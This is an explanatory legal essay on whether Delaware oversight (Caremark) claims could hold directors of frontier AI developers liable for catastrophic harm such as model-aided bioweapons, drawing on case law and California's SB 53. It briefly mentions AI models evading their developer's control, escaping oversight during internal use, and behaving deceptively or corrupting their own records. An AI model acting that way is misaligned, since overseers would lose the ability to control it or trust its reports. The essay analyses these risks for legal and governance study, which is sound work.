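# Whether catastrophic AI risk could make company directors liable for failed oversight

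## The oversight duty and the AI risks it would have to cover

The directors of a Delaware corporation have a duty to oversee the company. If they fail in that duty in bad faith, a shareholder can sue them on the company's behalf and ask the court to make them personally repay its losses. Lawyers call this an oversight claim, or a Caremark claim, after the 1996 case that shaped it. Delaware's rules apply widely because American courts generally judge directors by the law of the state where their company is incorporated, and about two thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, according to the corporate counsel Patrick Meson. Oversight suits have so far dealt with matters such as kickbacks to doctors, money laundering, contaminated ice cream and aircraft safety, but not with catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence.

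Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, is about to release a new one. Its head of safety testing tells the board that the model gives usable help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The directors ask no questions and set no conditions, and the company releases the model. Months later, someone uses it to make a pathogen that kills people. Families sue the company, regulators fine it, and customers leave.

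A court might make the directors pay. The silence in that meeting is about the best evidence a plaintiff could have in an oversight suit, but it would settle only one part of the case.

### A suit on the company's behalf

The oversight claim belongs to the company, so the families of the dead could not bring it themselves. A shareholder would bring it on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any recovery would go to the company. In the example, the families would sue the developer under ordinary injury law. The shareholder would then try to recover from the directors what those suits, the fines and the lost business had cost the developer.

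A board normally decides whom its company sues, but a derivative suit lets a shareholder sue on the company's behalf without the board's approval. In *Stone v. Ritter*, Justice Holland (2006) explained for the Delaware Supreme Court that the shareholder must either ask the board to sue and show that it wrongly refused, or show that asking would have been futile because the directors could not judge the request impartially. Oversight plaintiffs usually argue futility, on the ground that the directors would be deciding whether to sue themselves. That argument works only if the complaint alleges particular facts showing that the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. Courts therefore consider the strength of the case at the start, on a motion to dismiss, and many suits end at that stage.

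Shareholders usually begin looking for those facts with a books-and-records demand, a statutory request to inspect board documents. The documents can also defeat the suit. In *Stone*, the plaintiffs built their complaint around a consultant's report on the company's compliance program, and the court used the same report to show that the board had been paying attention.

### No reporting system, or ignored warnings

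Before 1996, Delaware directors could mostly wait for signs of wrongdoing before acting, because the state's Supreme Court had held in 1963 that directors with no cause for suspicion need not set up a "corporate system of espionage" to look for it. Chancellor Allen (1996) read that ruling narrowly in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Prosecutors had charged Caremark, a health-care company, with paying doctors to refer patients to it. The company pleaded guilty to one felony count of mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all. Allen concluded that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for getting important information to them. He also set a very high bar for liability, requiring "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight."

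Allen wrote this while approving a settlement, so he did not have to decide whether anyone was liable. He thought the claims against Caremark's directors were extremely weak and called the theory behind them "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". The plaintiffs had already dropped their only demand for money. Under the settlement, the company agreed to form a compliance committee and accepted some new undertakings, and the plaintiffs' lawyers received $816,000 plus expenses.

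Ten years later, in *Stone*, Holland divided the claim into the two forms that courts still use. In the first, the directors utterly failed to put any reporting system or controls in place. In the second, they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so prevented themselves from learning of risks that needed their attention. The usual evidence for the second form is that the board ignored a red flag, meaning a warning that reaches the directors and points to a serious legal or safety failure.

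The *Stone* plaintiffs could prove neither. Employees of AmSouth, an Alabama bank, had failed to report suspicious transactions, and the bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties. But the bank had a compliance department of nineteen professionals, the responsible officer gave the board a yearly presentation, and a committee reviewed the program every quarter. The plaintiffs also conceded that no red flag had reached the directors. Holland objected that they were equating a bad outcome with bad faith.

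The claim looked close to theoretical until *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, which arose from a 2015 listeria outbreak at Blue Bell Creameries. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce. It then ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment that diluted its shareholders. Chief Justice Strine (2019) found that the complaint described a board with no food-safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no rule for passing safety reports upward. Managers had received warnings, but the board had heard nothing of substance. Because the company made only ice cream, this was enough to support an inference of bad faith, and the court let the suit go ahead. The test remained modest. As Cooley PubCo (2019), a law-firm blog, explained, directors had to try to set up a board-level system, but the system did not have to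 be effective.

In the example, the developer's reporting line carried the warning to the board, so a plaintiff would plead that the directors ignored it. If the head of testing had told only the chief executive, and no procedure had required anyone to tell the board, the case would look like Blue Bell's. The chief executive might also be a defendant, because in 2023 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for company disputes, extended the oversight duty to officers, each within their own area of responsibility.

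### Bad faith and exculpation

Bad faith here means conscious disregard of a known duty, which is worse than even gross negligence. Holland required a plaintiff to show that the directors knew they were not discharging their obligations. The directors need not have known that disaster would follow. This matters for AI because a board will rarely be certain that a model is dangerous, but it may know that it has done nothing about a warning.

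The requirement is harder for plaintiffs to meet than the one Allen first described. He treated oversight as part of the duty of care, and among the things a plaintiff had to prove was that directors knew or "should have known" of violations. *Stone* moved the claim to the duty of loyalty, on the reasoning that a director who knowingly neglects the job is not acting loyally toward the company.

The move also determined which directors can avoid paying damages. Delaware lets a company put an exculpation clause in its charter, which frees directors from damages for careless decisions, even grossly careless ones. Meson describes such clauses as routine. They do not cover disloyalty or bad faith. Under such a clause, a director who misjudged a safety warning through gross carelessness owes no damages, but one who consciously ignored it is not protected.

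Allen argued that a demanding test for liability benefits shareholders, because capable people would otherwise refuse to serve on boards, and the remaining threat of liability would still push directors to do the job honestly. He also worried about hindsight, and about judges who know less about the business than the directors they are judging. These reasons concern investors, so they are weaker where most of the harm would fall on people unconnected to the company, as it would in an AI catastrophe, although derivative suits were never meant to protect those people.

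Directors rarely say that they are ignoring a duty, so courts infer it from minutes and agendas, including what is missing from them. Proving that inference at trial is much harder than getting it past a motion to dismiss. The Blue Bell trial did not finish until March 2026, and an analyst for Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) still thought a win for the directors highly probable, even though their testimony about the reporting system had surprised the court. Caremark trials are very rare. Bloomberg Law called this one the first, but Yehonatan Shiman, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026, points to an earlier one at a public company, when an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025.

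### How large a catastrophe

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk. It took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

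The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models. It also excludes lawful federal activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The pathogen in the example would qualify if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people and the model's help was not publicly available elsewhere.

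Legislators wrote this definition to set what developers must disclose, and a Delaware judge does not have to use it in an oversight case. It is still a useful yardstick, but it sets a minimum level of harm and no maximum, so it covers both an accident that injures 51 people and the collapse of a country. That difference matters greatly for an oversight claim, which requires a company that can lose money and a court that can order someone to repay it. It therefore helps to separate events into three sizes.

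A **contained incident** is an AI failure whose costs the company can pay and survive. Caremark, AmSouth and Blue Bell all survived losses from other kinds of failure, though Blue Bell barely did. After a contained incident, the company has a definite loss that its shareholders have a reason to want recovered.

A **disaster larger than the company** causes more harm than the company and its insurers can pay for, while courts and markets still work. A judge could still find the directors liable, but the shares may be worthless by then, and the directors' own assets will be tiny compared with the harm.

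A **civilization-scale event** destroys or disables the institutions that enforce liability. The prospect of an oversight claim can therefore influence directors only before the event, and they have little reason to fear a claim that no court could hear.

How much a harm threatens a company depends on the company's finances as well as the size of the harm. SB 53 counts a frontier developer as "large" once its group's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. For a developer just above that line, $1 billion in damage is about two years' revenue and might well put it out of business, though a much richer rival could pay the same amount and survive.

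### Where the law stands

Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), three lawyers at the firm WilmerHale, wrote in May 2026 that no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk, and none appears to have done so by early October. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) describes a Court of Chancery ruling in a fraud case involving AI, but that ruling concerned false claims about what a product could do and did not change the oversight duty.

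Rulings on oversight of other risks have gone both ways. In early 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss claims that certain directors and officers of eXp World Holdings had ignored clear red flags of sexual misconduct, according to Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026). In August, it dismissed claims against Boeing's board over the door plug that blew off a jet in 2024. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, read the decision as confirming that bad faith remains difficult to plead even after a widely publicized event.

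Commentators mostly expect the old standard to carry over. The law professor Pierluigi Matera argues in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI does not change the bad-faith test but does change the evidence by which directors show good faith. He is discussing companies that use AI to watch for fraud or compliance failures. The software may filter out a warning the board needed, and he points out that directors cannot consciously disregard a warning that never appeared. For a frontier developer, the AI model is the product, and people test it for danger before release. Its position looks closer to that of an ice cream maker whose product contains listeria, which should make the existing cases easier to apply. Test results on a model can be ambiguous, though, which could let directors say that they did not understand what they had been told.

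### What a successful claim would need

For the directors in the example to pay, all of the following would have to hold:

1. Dangerous model capabilities count as "mission critical", the courts' label for a risk so central to a company that the board itself must have a way to monitor it.
2. The directors failed to oversee the risk. If they understood it and chose to run it, they may have the protection of the business judgment rule, the presumption that shields informed, disinterested, good-faith decisions from second-guessing.
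3. The company's published safety policy and its board committees do not amount to proof that the directors acted in good faith.
4. The harm to outsiders became a loss to the company, and the oversight failure caused it. Allen warned in *Caremark* that no reporting system prevents every loss.
5. A shareholder exists who has the right to sue and wants to.
6. The suit comes at a time when there is something to recover, which may rule out suing before any harm has happened.
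7. The company, or someone who can take over its claims, outlasts the event, and so do the courts.
8. The directors or their insurers have money to pay with.

All eight conditions are most likely to be met in a contained incident. A board deciding whether to delay a release would have to weigh them in advance, and the chance of meeting every condition falls quickly as conditions are added. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, the claim would succeed about 17% of the time. The real conditions are not independent, and some are far less likely than 80% to be met in the largest disasters.

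## Whether catastrophic AI risk counts as mission critical

Delaware judges coined the label "mission critical" and have never fully defined it. In the Blue Bell case, the state's Supreme Court looked for any sign that the directors had tried to stay informed about a "compliance issue intrinsically critical to the company's business operation" (quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019). This wording is more useful than the label because it contains two requirements. The risk must be central to the business, and it must be a compliance issue, which means some law has to govern it. Catastrophic AI risk would probably meet the first requirement at a company that makes only frontier models, but until 2026 it would have been hard to say which law met the second.

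### How judges have applied the label

Judges have paid most attention to whether a company depends on a single product, whether its failures can injure or kill people, and whether it must obey a regulator's rules. Blue Bell met all three criteria, because it sold only ice cream, contaminated ice cream can kill people, and food-safety rules governed its plants. Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards* notes that the court also reasoned that a company with one product could thrive only if its customers were confident that the product was safe to eat.

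Three months later, the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to the drug company Clovis Oncology. Its directors had allegedly ignored signs that the company was breaking a clinical trial's protocol and the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules. Skadden (2021) reports that the court described Clovis as a "monoline company" in a "highly regulated industry". Physical danger was less prominent than at Blue Bell, because the alleged failing was in how Clovis tested a drug. In 2021, A&O Shearman reports, a judge largely refused to dismiss claims against Boeing's directors after two fatal crashes. Boeing builds military aircraft and satellites as well as airliners, so that case had physical danger and a strict regulator but no single product. The rulings suggest that a company need not have all of these features.

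These rulings came on motions to dismiss, when judges assume the complaint's allegations are true, so judges have rarely had to test the "mission critical" label against evidence. A commentator named Favia said in Bloomberg Government's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* that an opinion after the trial could clarify how broadly the term applies.

Whether a risk is labeled mission critical also matters more for some oversight claims than for others. In *Ontario Provincial Council of Carpenters' Pension Trust Fund v. Walton*, a case about Walmart's opioid sales, Laster (2023) required a shareholder who complains of a missing reporting system to show that the problem lay in a "central compliance area" that directors acting in good faith would have monitored. He described a claim over ignored warnings without requiring the risk to be central.

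This helps the shareholder in the bioweapon-warning example. The warning reached the board, so the suit might survive even if the judge never called dangerous capabilities mission critical. The shareholder would need that finding only if the warning had not reached the directors.

### A company that sells only frontier models

The single-product factor is the easiest to meet for a company whose only business is frontier models. Such a company may sell a chat assistant, a coding tool and model access for other software companies, but all of these run on the same few models. If a model has a dangerous capability, every product built on it may have that capability too.

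The commercial reasoning from Blue Bell applies less well to AI developers. People stop buying ice cream that might poison them, but a bank that uses a model to write software is in no danger from the information about pathogens the model can provide, and it might keep paying for the model after a stranger misused that information. The developer's survival would depend more on lawsuits, regulators and public anger than on customers' fears for their own safety. That difference probably would not defeat a claim, since Boeing's customers are airlines, and most of the people who die in a crash have never bought anything from Boeing.

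Physical danger looks just as easy to show when the risk is mass death, but there are two complications. The first is that models are software. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post from March 2026, warns that the Blue Bell ruling arose from an immediate threat to physical safety and that Delaware courts have not automatically extended it to software risks. For example, after hackers obtained the personal information of 500 million Marriott guests, a shareholder sued, alleging that the board had failed to take proper precautions. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in October 2021. Troutman's *Delaware Court of Chancery Highlights Seriousness of Cybersecurity Concerns* (2021) describes the decision as taking cybersecurity seriously while keeping the standard for liability high, and notes that some of the claims came too late. But the harm at Marriott was a loss of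 privacy, whereas a model that helps someone make a pathogen threatens lives. It would be odd for a court to treat those deaths as less physical because software contributed to them.

The other complication is that somebody else usually does the harm. Listeria in ice cream sickens people directly, but a model's help with a weapon hurts nobody until someone builds and uses the weapon. The opioid cases are therefore a closer comparison. A pharmacy's pills do much of their damage after they reach people who should not have them, and federal law requires pharmacies to guard against that. Laster let claims about those duties go ahead against Walmart's directors. So what other people do with its product can be a central compliance problem for a company, at least where a statute requires the company to take precautions.

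Directors could also point out that no AI model is known to have caused a catastrophe of this size, whereas food makers have long known about contamination. A court might accept this as an excuse for a board's slow response, but the excuse is weaker if the company's own staff have tested for the danger and found it.

Regulation is the hardest factor. An airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, and a new drug needs approval before it is sold, but in the United States a frontier developer needs no general license to release a model. The law firm Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) calls AI regulation fractured and behind the technology, and concludes that directors have no baseline of compliance to assure them they have done enough. The paper is mainly about companies that use AI, but the point also applies to those that build it. Without a baseline, directors who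 are sued have no official checklist to show a judge, and the shareholder suing them has fewer rules to accuse them of ignoring.

### The argument that AI is a small part of a large company

Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, Microsoft from software and cloud computing, and Amazon from retail and cloud computing, though each also develops its own AI models. Directors of these groups could argue that Blue Bell made only ice cream, while their company would still do well if it stopped training frontier models. On this view, a risk in one modest part of the group would be the managers' responsibility, and a board with limited time could reasonably focus on other matters.

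This argument has some force, because the courts in Blue Bell and Clovis relied on the companies' dependence on one product. But the Court of Chancery has since allowed oversight claims about parts of much larger companies, most notably AmerisourceBergen and Walmart.

The drug distributor AmerisourceBergen had an indirect subsidiary, called Pharmacy in the litigation, that only filled syringes with cancer drugs. Manufacturers put slightly more of a drug into each vial than the label states, to allow for spillage and air bubbles. According to the complaint in *Teamsters Local 443 v. Chou*, Pharmacy pooled the leftovers from many vials in unclean conditions and sold them in extra syringes. Potter Anderson's *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Chou* recounts that Pharmacy had not registered with the FDA as a manufacturer or repackager, and that it paid technicians higher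 bonuses for producing more syringes from leftovers. The scheme led to about $885 million in criminal and civil penalties, according to Miller (2020), *Delaware Court Says Board Must Properly Monitor 'Mission Critical' Compliance Risk*, an article from a law firm that represents investors.

In August 2020, Vice Chancellor Glasscock refused to dismiss the suit. He found that the complaint supported an inference that the directors had ignored red flags about a failure to comply with drug safety rules. National Law Review's *Chancery Court Sustains Derivative Action Alleging Caremark Claims* describes that failure as mission critical. The case against the parent's directors could proceed even though the subsidiary played only a small role in the group. Glasscock thought the board should have been rigorous in its oversight because the company worked in a heavily regulated industry where mistakes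 endanger patients.

The warnings in *Chou* were unusually good evidence. Troutman's *The Latest Successful Caremark Claim* lists them:

- An outside law firm had reported that the specialty-drug division, and with it Pharmacy, stood outside the company's compliance system.
- A former executive of that division had filed a whistleblower suit alleging that Pharmacy's business was essentially illegal. The directors signed annual reports that disclosed the suit.
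- Federal prosecutors had sent a subpoena. The directors signed an annual report disclosing that too, and no board or committee minutes mentioned it.

Glasscock thought the board probably also lacked an effective reporting system, but he based his ruling mainly on the ignored warnings. *Chou* therefore provides less guidance than it could have on when a board must build a reporting system for one small unit.

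The earlier opinion in *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Chou* is also a weaker precedent against Alphabet than it first appears, because AmerisourceBergen's many subsidiaries all worked in one field. In a later opinion in the case, Glasscock (2023) described the company as the largest American drug distributor or services company dedicated only to the pharmaceutical supply channel. Drug safety law mattered throughout the group, whereas Alphabet's advertising business has no similar connection to the control of biological weapons.

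In that later opinion, Glasscock dismissed the suit after examining the work of a special litigation committee, which the board had appointed to decide whether the suit served the company's interests. The committee eventually had a single independent member, who concluded that most of the directors had breached no duty. The fuller record showed that the audit committee met about ten times a year and heard from compliance or legal staff at roughly half of those meetings. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in a short order (Traynor 2024, *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Cencora, Inc*). The 2020 ruling still shows what a complaint must allege, but it is not a finding that AmerisourceBergen's directors acted in bad faith.

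Walmart is a better test, because it really is diversified. It sells groceries, clothes and almost everything else, and it also runs more than 5,000 pharmacies. Its health division had brought in at least 8% of its yearly revenue since 2011. In November 2022 the company announced a $3.1 billion settlement to resolve most of the opioid claims against it, and shareholders sued to recover such losses from directors and officers. The case produced separate rulings on whether the suit came in time and on whether the complaint was strong enough. Laster's second ruling, from April 2023, divided the complaint into three groups of claims:

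| Claims about | Ruling in April 2023 |
|---|---|
| Walmart's settlement with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which required its pharmacies to improve their controls | Went ahead |
| Walmart's duties under federal drug law as a pharmacy | Went ahead |
| Walmart's duties under federal drug law as a wholesale distributor | Dismissed |

The DEA settlement mattered because it contained specific, enforceable promises to Walmart's main regulator about building a compliance system by a set date. Walmart wrote extensive policies, but the documents supported an inference that the directors learned the company was not keeping its promises and could not do so before the agreement expired, and that they then did nothing except talk to lawyers. Laster also saw a motive, since opioid prescriptions brought customers into the stores and better compliance would have cost money and slowed the pharmacists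 down. The parties later settled for $123 million and a promise that Walmart would keep certain governance practices for at least five years, according to Berman Tabacco (2025), one of the plaintiffs' law firms.

A division that has heavy legal duties can expose a diversified company's directors to an oversight claim even if it brings in a modest share of revenue. Alphabet's directors could still argue that their case differs from Walmart's, because eight percent of Walmart's revenue is tens of billions of dollars a year and Walmart told investors that its business depended on complying with its legal obligations. Neither ruling sets a minimum share of revenue, and a model-training unit that earned far less would be a new case.

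Another passage in Laster's opinion may be more useful to shareholders of a technology group. He imagined a board that had no system for monitoring some risk. That might be a sensible decision at first, because directors' time is scarce, but it becomes harder to defend as evidence builds that the risk has become a core compliance risk. At some tipping point, the missing system can support a claim. Technology groups may well have begun training models as research that did not need the board's attention. A shareholder could naturally argue that the tipping point came when a statute first required the company to assess catastrophic risk.

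### Whether a shared system makes the risk central

*The Ungovernable Machine* answers the small-revenue argument differently. The post concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems change how they improve and carry those changes into later versions, with little human control. It treats such a system as infrastructure for a company's products. If ten product lines run on one self-modifying system, a failure can spread through all ten at once. On this view, a diversified company is more exposed than one with a single product, and its directors cannot dismiss the failure as a local loss.

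This is a prediction, and the post acknowledges that no court has yet held that the safety of such systems is mission critical. Judges' past reasoning gives it some support, because they ask how central a risk is to the company's operations, and counting product lines is only one way to judge that. A search engine, an advertising system and an office suite may all depend on the same family of models. If those models began to behave deceptively or corrupt their own records, the problem could affect most of the company's customers within hours.

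The argument works well for loss of control, where the model that goes wrong is the one running inside the company's products, but it works badly for misuse. If somebody uses one of Google's models to design a pathogen, Google Search and YouTube keep working as before. The deaths may lead to enormous lawsuits, but those would result from the scale of the harm and have little to do with Google's products sharing a model. For misuse, a shareholder would do better to rely on the Walmart case.

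The argument may also apply too broadly. A group's products share electricity, data centers and payroll software, and a failure in any of those could spread just as quickly. Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risk, as the dismissal of the suit over the SolarWinds cyberattack showed. A technical failure that spreads through every product is a serious business risk, but it becomes a compliance issue only if a law requires the company to guard against it.

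Matera makes a related prediction on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that AI will become critical in the legal sense once a company depends on it to meet its legal duties, as when a bank uses it to detect money laundering or a technology company uses it to comply with content-moderation rules. This forecast is safer than the Stanford one because the compliance duty already exists, so a court would have to do very little that is new. However, it concerns a diversified group's use of AI in its own compliance work and has little bearing on the dangers of a model that the group sells to others.

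### The laws that supply a duty

Delaware's courts tie oversight liability to violations of law partly because directors cannot choose to have the company break the law, though they can take large business risks, including some legal risk. Laster quoted an earlier decision about the mining company Massey Energy: "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." If a shareholder can show that directors knowingly let the company violate a statute, the business judgment rule does not protect the directors.

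Shareholders worried about catastrophic AI risk had few statutes to point to until California passed SB 53, which covers the largest American developers. As described in *Corporate Governance 2026* (Fontenot, Broder and colleagues, 2026), the law reaches quite far into a developer's management. The company must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risks, whether it uses outsiders to check those assessments, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and what internal governance ensures the framework is followed. The framework must also address the risk that a model used internally escapes oversight.

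New York has passed the RAISE Act, Illinois legislators have taken up the same subject in SB 315, and the European Union's AI Act includes rules for general-purpose models. The table lists the main duties under the California, New York and EU laws.

| Law | What it requires of the largest developers | From when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents to the state; send it summaries of risk assessments from internal use, normally every three months; protect whistleblowers | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
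| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, for models with "systemic risk" | Test models, including by simulated attack; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the models against theft and intrusion | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

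The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a developer that barely qualifies as large under SB 53. European fines could be much bigger, since 3% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion would be more than $10 billion. But SB 53 would matter to a shareholder suing in Delaware even if the fine is small, because it gives catastrophic risk the same legal status that listeria has under food-safety rules.

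SB 53 may matter most where it makes a developer follow its own published framework. The state's Attorney General can then enforce a promise that was once voluntary, which brings the developer closer to Walmart's position after its settlement with the DEA. Suppose a framework says that the company will not release a model that gives serious help with biological weapons until certain safeguards are working. If directors know that the safeguards are not working and allow the release anyway, they have knowingly let the company break California law, which is more than taking a risk.

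The Act also makes it harder for directors to say nobody told them about a concern. Fontenot and colleagues note that large developers must have a process for employees to raise concerns, and must share those concerns and the company's responses with officers and directors every quarter. A developer that complied would be hard to sue for having no reporting system, but each quarterly report could contain a red flag that the directors would have to address.

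The Stanford post goes further and argues that SB 53 makes controlling self-improving systems a matter of statutory compliance for the most capable developers, however many other products they sell. This follows fairly directly from the Act, which applies to developers of large models and makes no exception for diversified groups. This reasoning answers the small-revenue argument better than the point about shared systems does, since advertising revenue does not reduce Alphabet's duties under SB 53. The post is less reliable on enforcement, because it attributes penalties to California's Office of Emergency Services. That office receives the incident reports, but under the Act the Attorney General sues for penalties.

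The post also says that a failure to file a report would not by itself show bad faith, and that a shareholder would have to use it as one fact among others. It says that a board that heard about SB 53 and ignored it has a bad-faith problem, but that a board whose lawyers never mentioned the Act does not. That seems too generous to the uninformed board. Ignorance did not get Blue Bell's directors out of their suit, and it might not protect a frontier developer's directors who had never asked what the law required on catastrophic risk.

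### Obeying the law while running the risk

Federal drug law requires pharmacists to refuse illegitimate prescriptions, and food-safety rules prohibit companies from selling contaminated ice cream. In both cases, the illegal conduct is also what hurts people, so a board that enforces compliance reduces the danger.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly work differently. They require developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk and to report what goes wrong, but leave them to decide how much danger is acceptable. A company could publish a framework with loose limits, follow it, file every report on time and release a model that it had found dangerous in its own tests. If the model then helped someone kill thousands of people, the shareholder might find no violation of either law.

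European law leaves less room for this. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to mitigate systemic risks as well as assess them, and the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But deciding how much mitigation is enough takes judgment, and it would be hard to accuse directors who had considered the question honestly of knowingly breaking the law.

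A violation may have little to do with the catastrophe. Suppose the developer in the example reported an earlier incident three weeks late. That would break the law, but the late report would not have given anyone the pathogen, and the loss it caused might be no more than a fine. A shareholder would want a breach that helped cause the disaster, such as skipping a safeguard that the framework promised. Companies write their own frameworks, which gives their lawyers a reason to promise as little as possible.

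Laster's opinion shows how a court might treat the board that complies. Under his reasoning, if lawyers advise that the company is probably obeying the law, though a regulator might disagree, the business judgment rule protects directors who go ahead with the project. If the lawyers instead advise that the company is breaking the law and will go on breaking it, but that the regulator is too busy to do much, directors who go ahead act in bad faith. A board that released a dangerous model within the limits of its own framework would have received something like the first kind of advice, however alarming the test results were.

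The shareholder would then have to rely on the warning itself. Laster acknowledged that a red flag can concern a threat of serious harm as well as a violation of law, so full compliance with SB 53 might not protect directors who heard that a model could help kill people and did nothing. Compliance would greatly help directors who discussed the warning and decided to release the model anyway.

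## Accepting a known risk versus failing to oversee it

In May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies have continued to build more capable models. An oversight claim depends on what directors knew, but an admission like this would usually help the directors more than a shareholder suing them, because oversight claims are meant for boards that paid no attention. Directors who understood a danger, discussed it and went ahead have made a decision, and the business judgment rule protects an informed, honest and lawful decision even when it ends badly.

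The admission is also too general to count as a red flag. A director can believe that AI might one day cause a catastrophe without knowing whether the model due for release next month can help someone make a pathogen. The judge who dismissed the door-plug suit against Boeing in August 2026 wrote that directors are not liable merely because a "generalized risk materialized", according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference To Directors In Risk Management Cases*. A test result on a particular model is much better evidence, but its value to a shareholder depends on how the directors responded to it.

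### Directors who misjudged a business risk

Citigroup lost enormous sums in the financial crisis on investments linked to subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. Before the crash, its chief executive, Charles Prince, had said that while the music was playing, you had to keep dancing. AI developers often defend themselves similarly, arguing that a company that stops alone only gives its place to a rival.

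The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009) arose when shareholders sued Citigroup's directors for failing to monitor the bank's exposure. Wachtell Lipton's *Chancery Court Affirms Business Judgment Rule Protection in Dismissing Allegations* (2009) notes that the red flags in their complaint were mostly press reports and public events. Chancellor Chandler dismissed the oversight claim. As Perkins Coie's *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009) summarizes the ruling, the duty of oversight is not meant to hold directors liable for failing to predict the future or for misjudging a business risk.

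Hindsight makes this kind of case hard to judge. Suppose two boards each approve an investment that later ruins the company. One board correctly put the chance of ruin at 1% and was unlucky, while the other said 1% when the evidence pointed to 20%. Both companies look the same after the crash, so a judge would have to redo the original estimate to tell the boards apart. This would be even harder for catastrophic AI risk, where estimates vary far more than they do for mortgage defaults.

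Chandler left some room for oversight claims. According to Potter Anderson's *In re Citigroup Inc., S'holder Deriv. Lit*, directors must still watch for employee misconduct and illegal activity, and they can be liable over ordinary business risks if they acted in bad faith. Gentile and Christensen (2009), two lawyers whose firm appeared in the case, say the court acknowledged for the first time that Delaware directors have a duty to oversee business risk. They add that the ruling made a claim for breaching that duty even harder to win than an ordinary oversight claim.

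According to Troutman's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses Claims for Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2009), the only claim Chandler let the shareholders pursue was that Prince's $68 million exit package was waste, meaning a deal so one-sided that no sensible person would think the company got fair value. A frontier developer's shareholders could rarely use that theory against a model release, because a release usually brings in a lot of money.

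Two years later, Goldman Sachs shareholders challenged a pay policy that they said encouraged risk. According to the complaint, which *Court of Chancery Dismisses Breach of Fiduciary Duty, Waste and Caremark Claims* (Brady, 2011) quotes, the bank paid its managers a percentage of net revenue "without regard to risk". Managers therefore shared in the gains from dangerous bets, while shareholders bore most of the losses. The law professor Paul Regan recounts that the shareholders also brought an oversight claim, alleging that the pay plan had led to unethical and illegal practices as well as reckless ones.

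Vice Chancellor Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in *In re The Goldman Sachs Group, Inc. Shareholder Litigation* (2011). He thought the alleged facts, even if true, showed only that the directors had made poor business decisions (Justia, 2011). Bayard (2011), a Delaware law firm, suggested that the ruling might end oversight claims based only on business risk. If a frontier developer paid its managers for revenue and early releases, with no deduction for safety failures, its shareholders could make much the same complaint, and its directors could answer that they had at most made a poor business decision.

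The SolarWinds case is closer to AI misuse because outsiders did the harm. Hackers broke into the software company's update system and used it to enter the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. Shareholders alleged that the board had failed to oversee cybersecurity. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed, because the complaint lacked particular facts showing bad faith. The shareholders could not point to a law that SolarWinds had broken. The Stanford Law School post on self-improving AI concludes from the ruling that a suit has a better chance if it presents the danger as a matter of legal compliance or safety.

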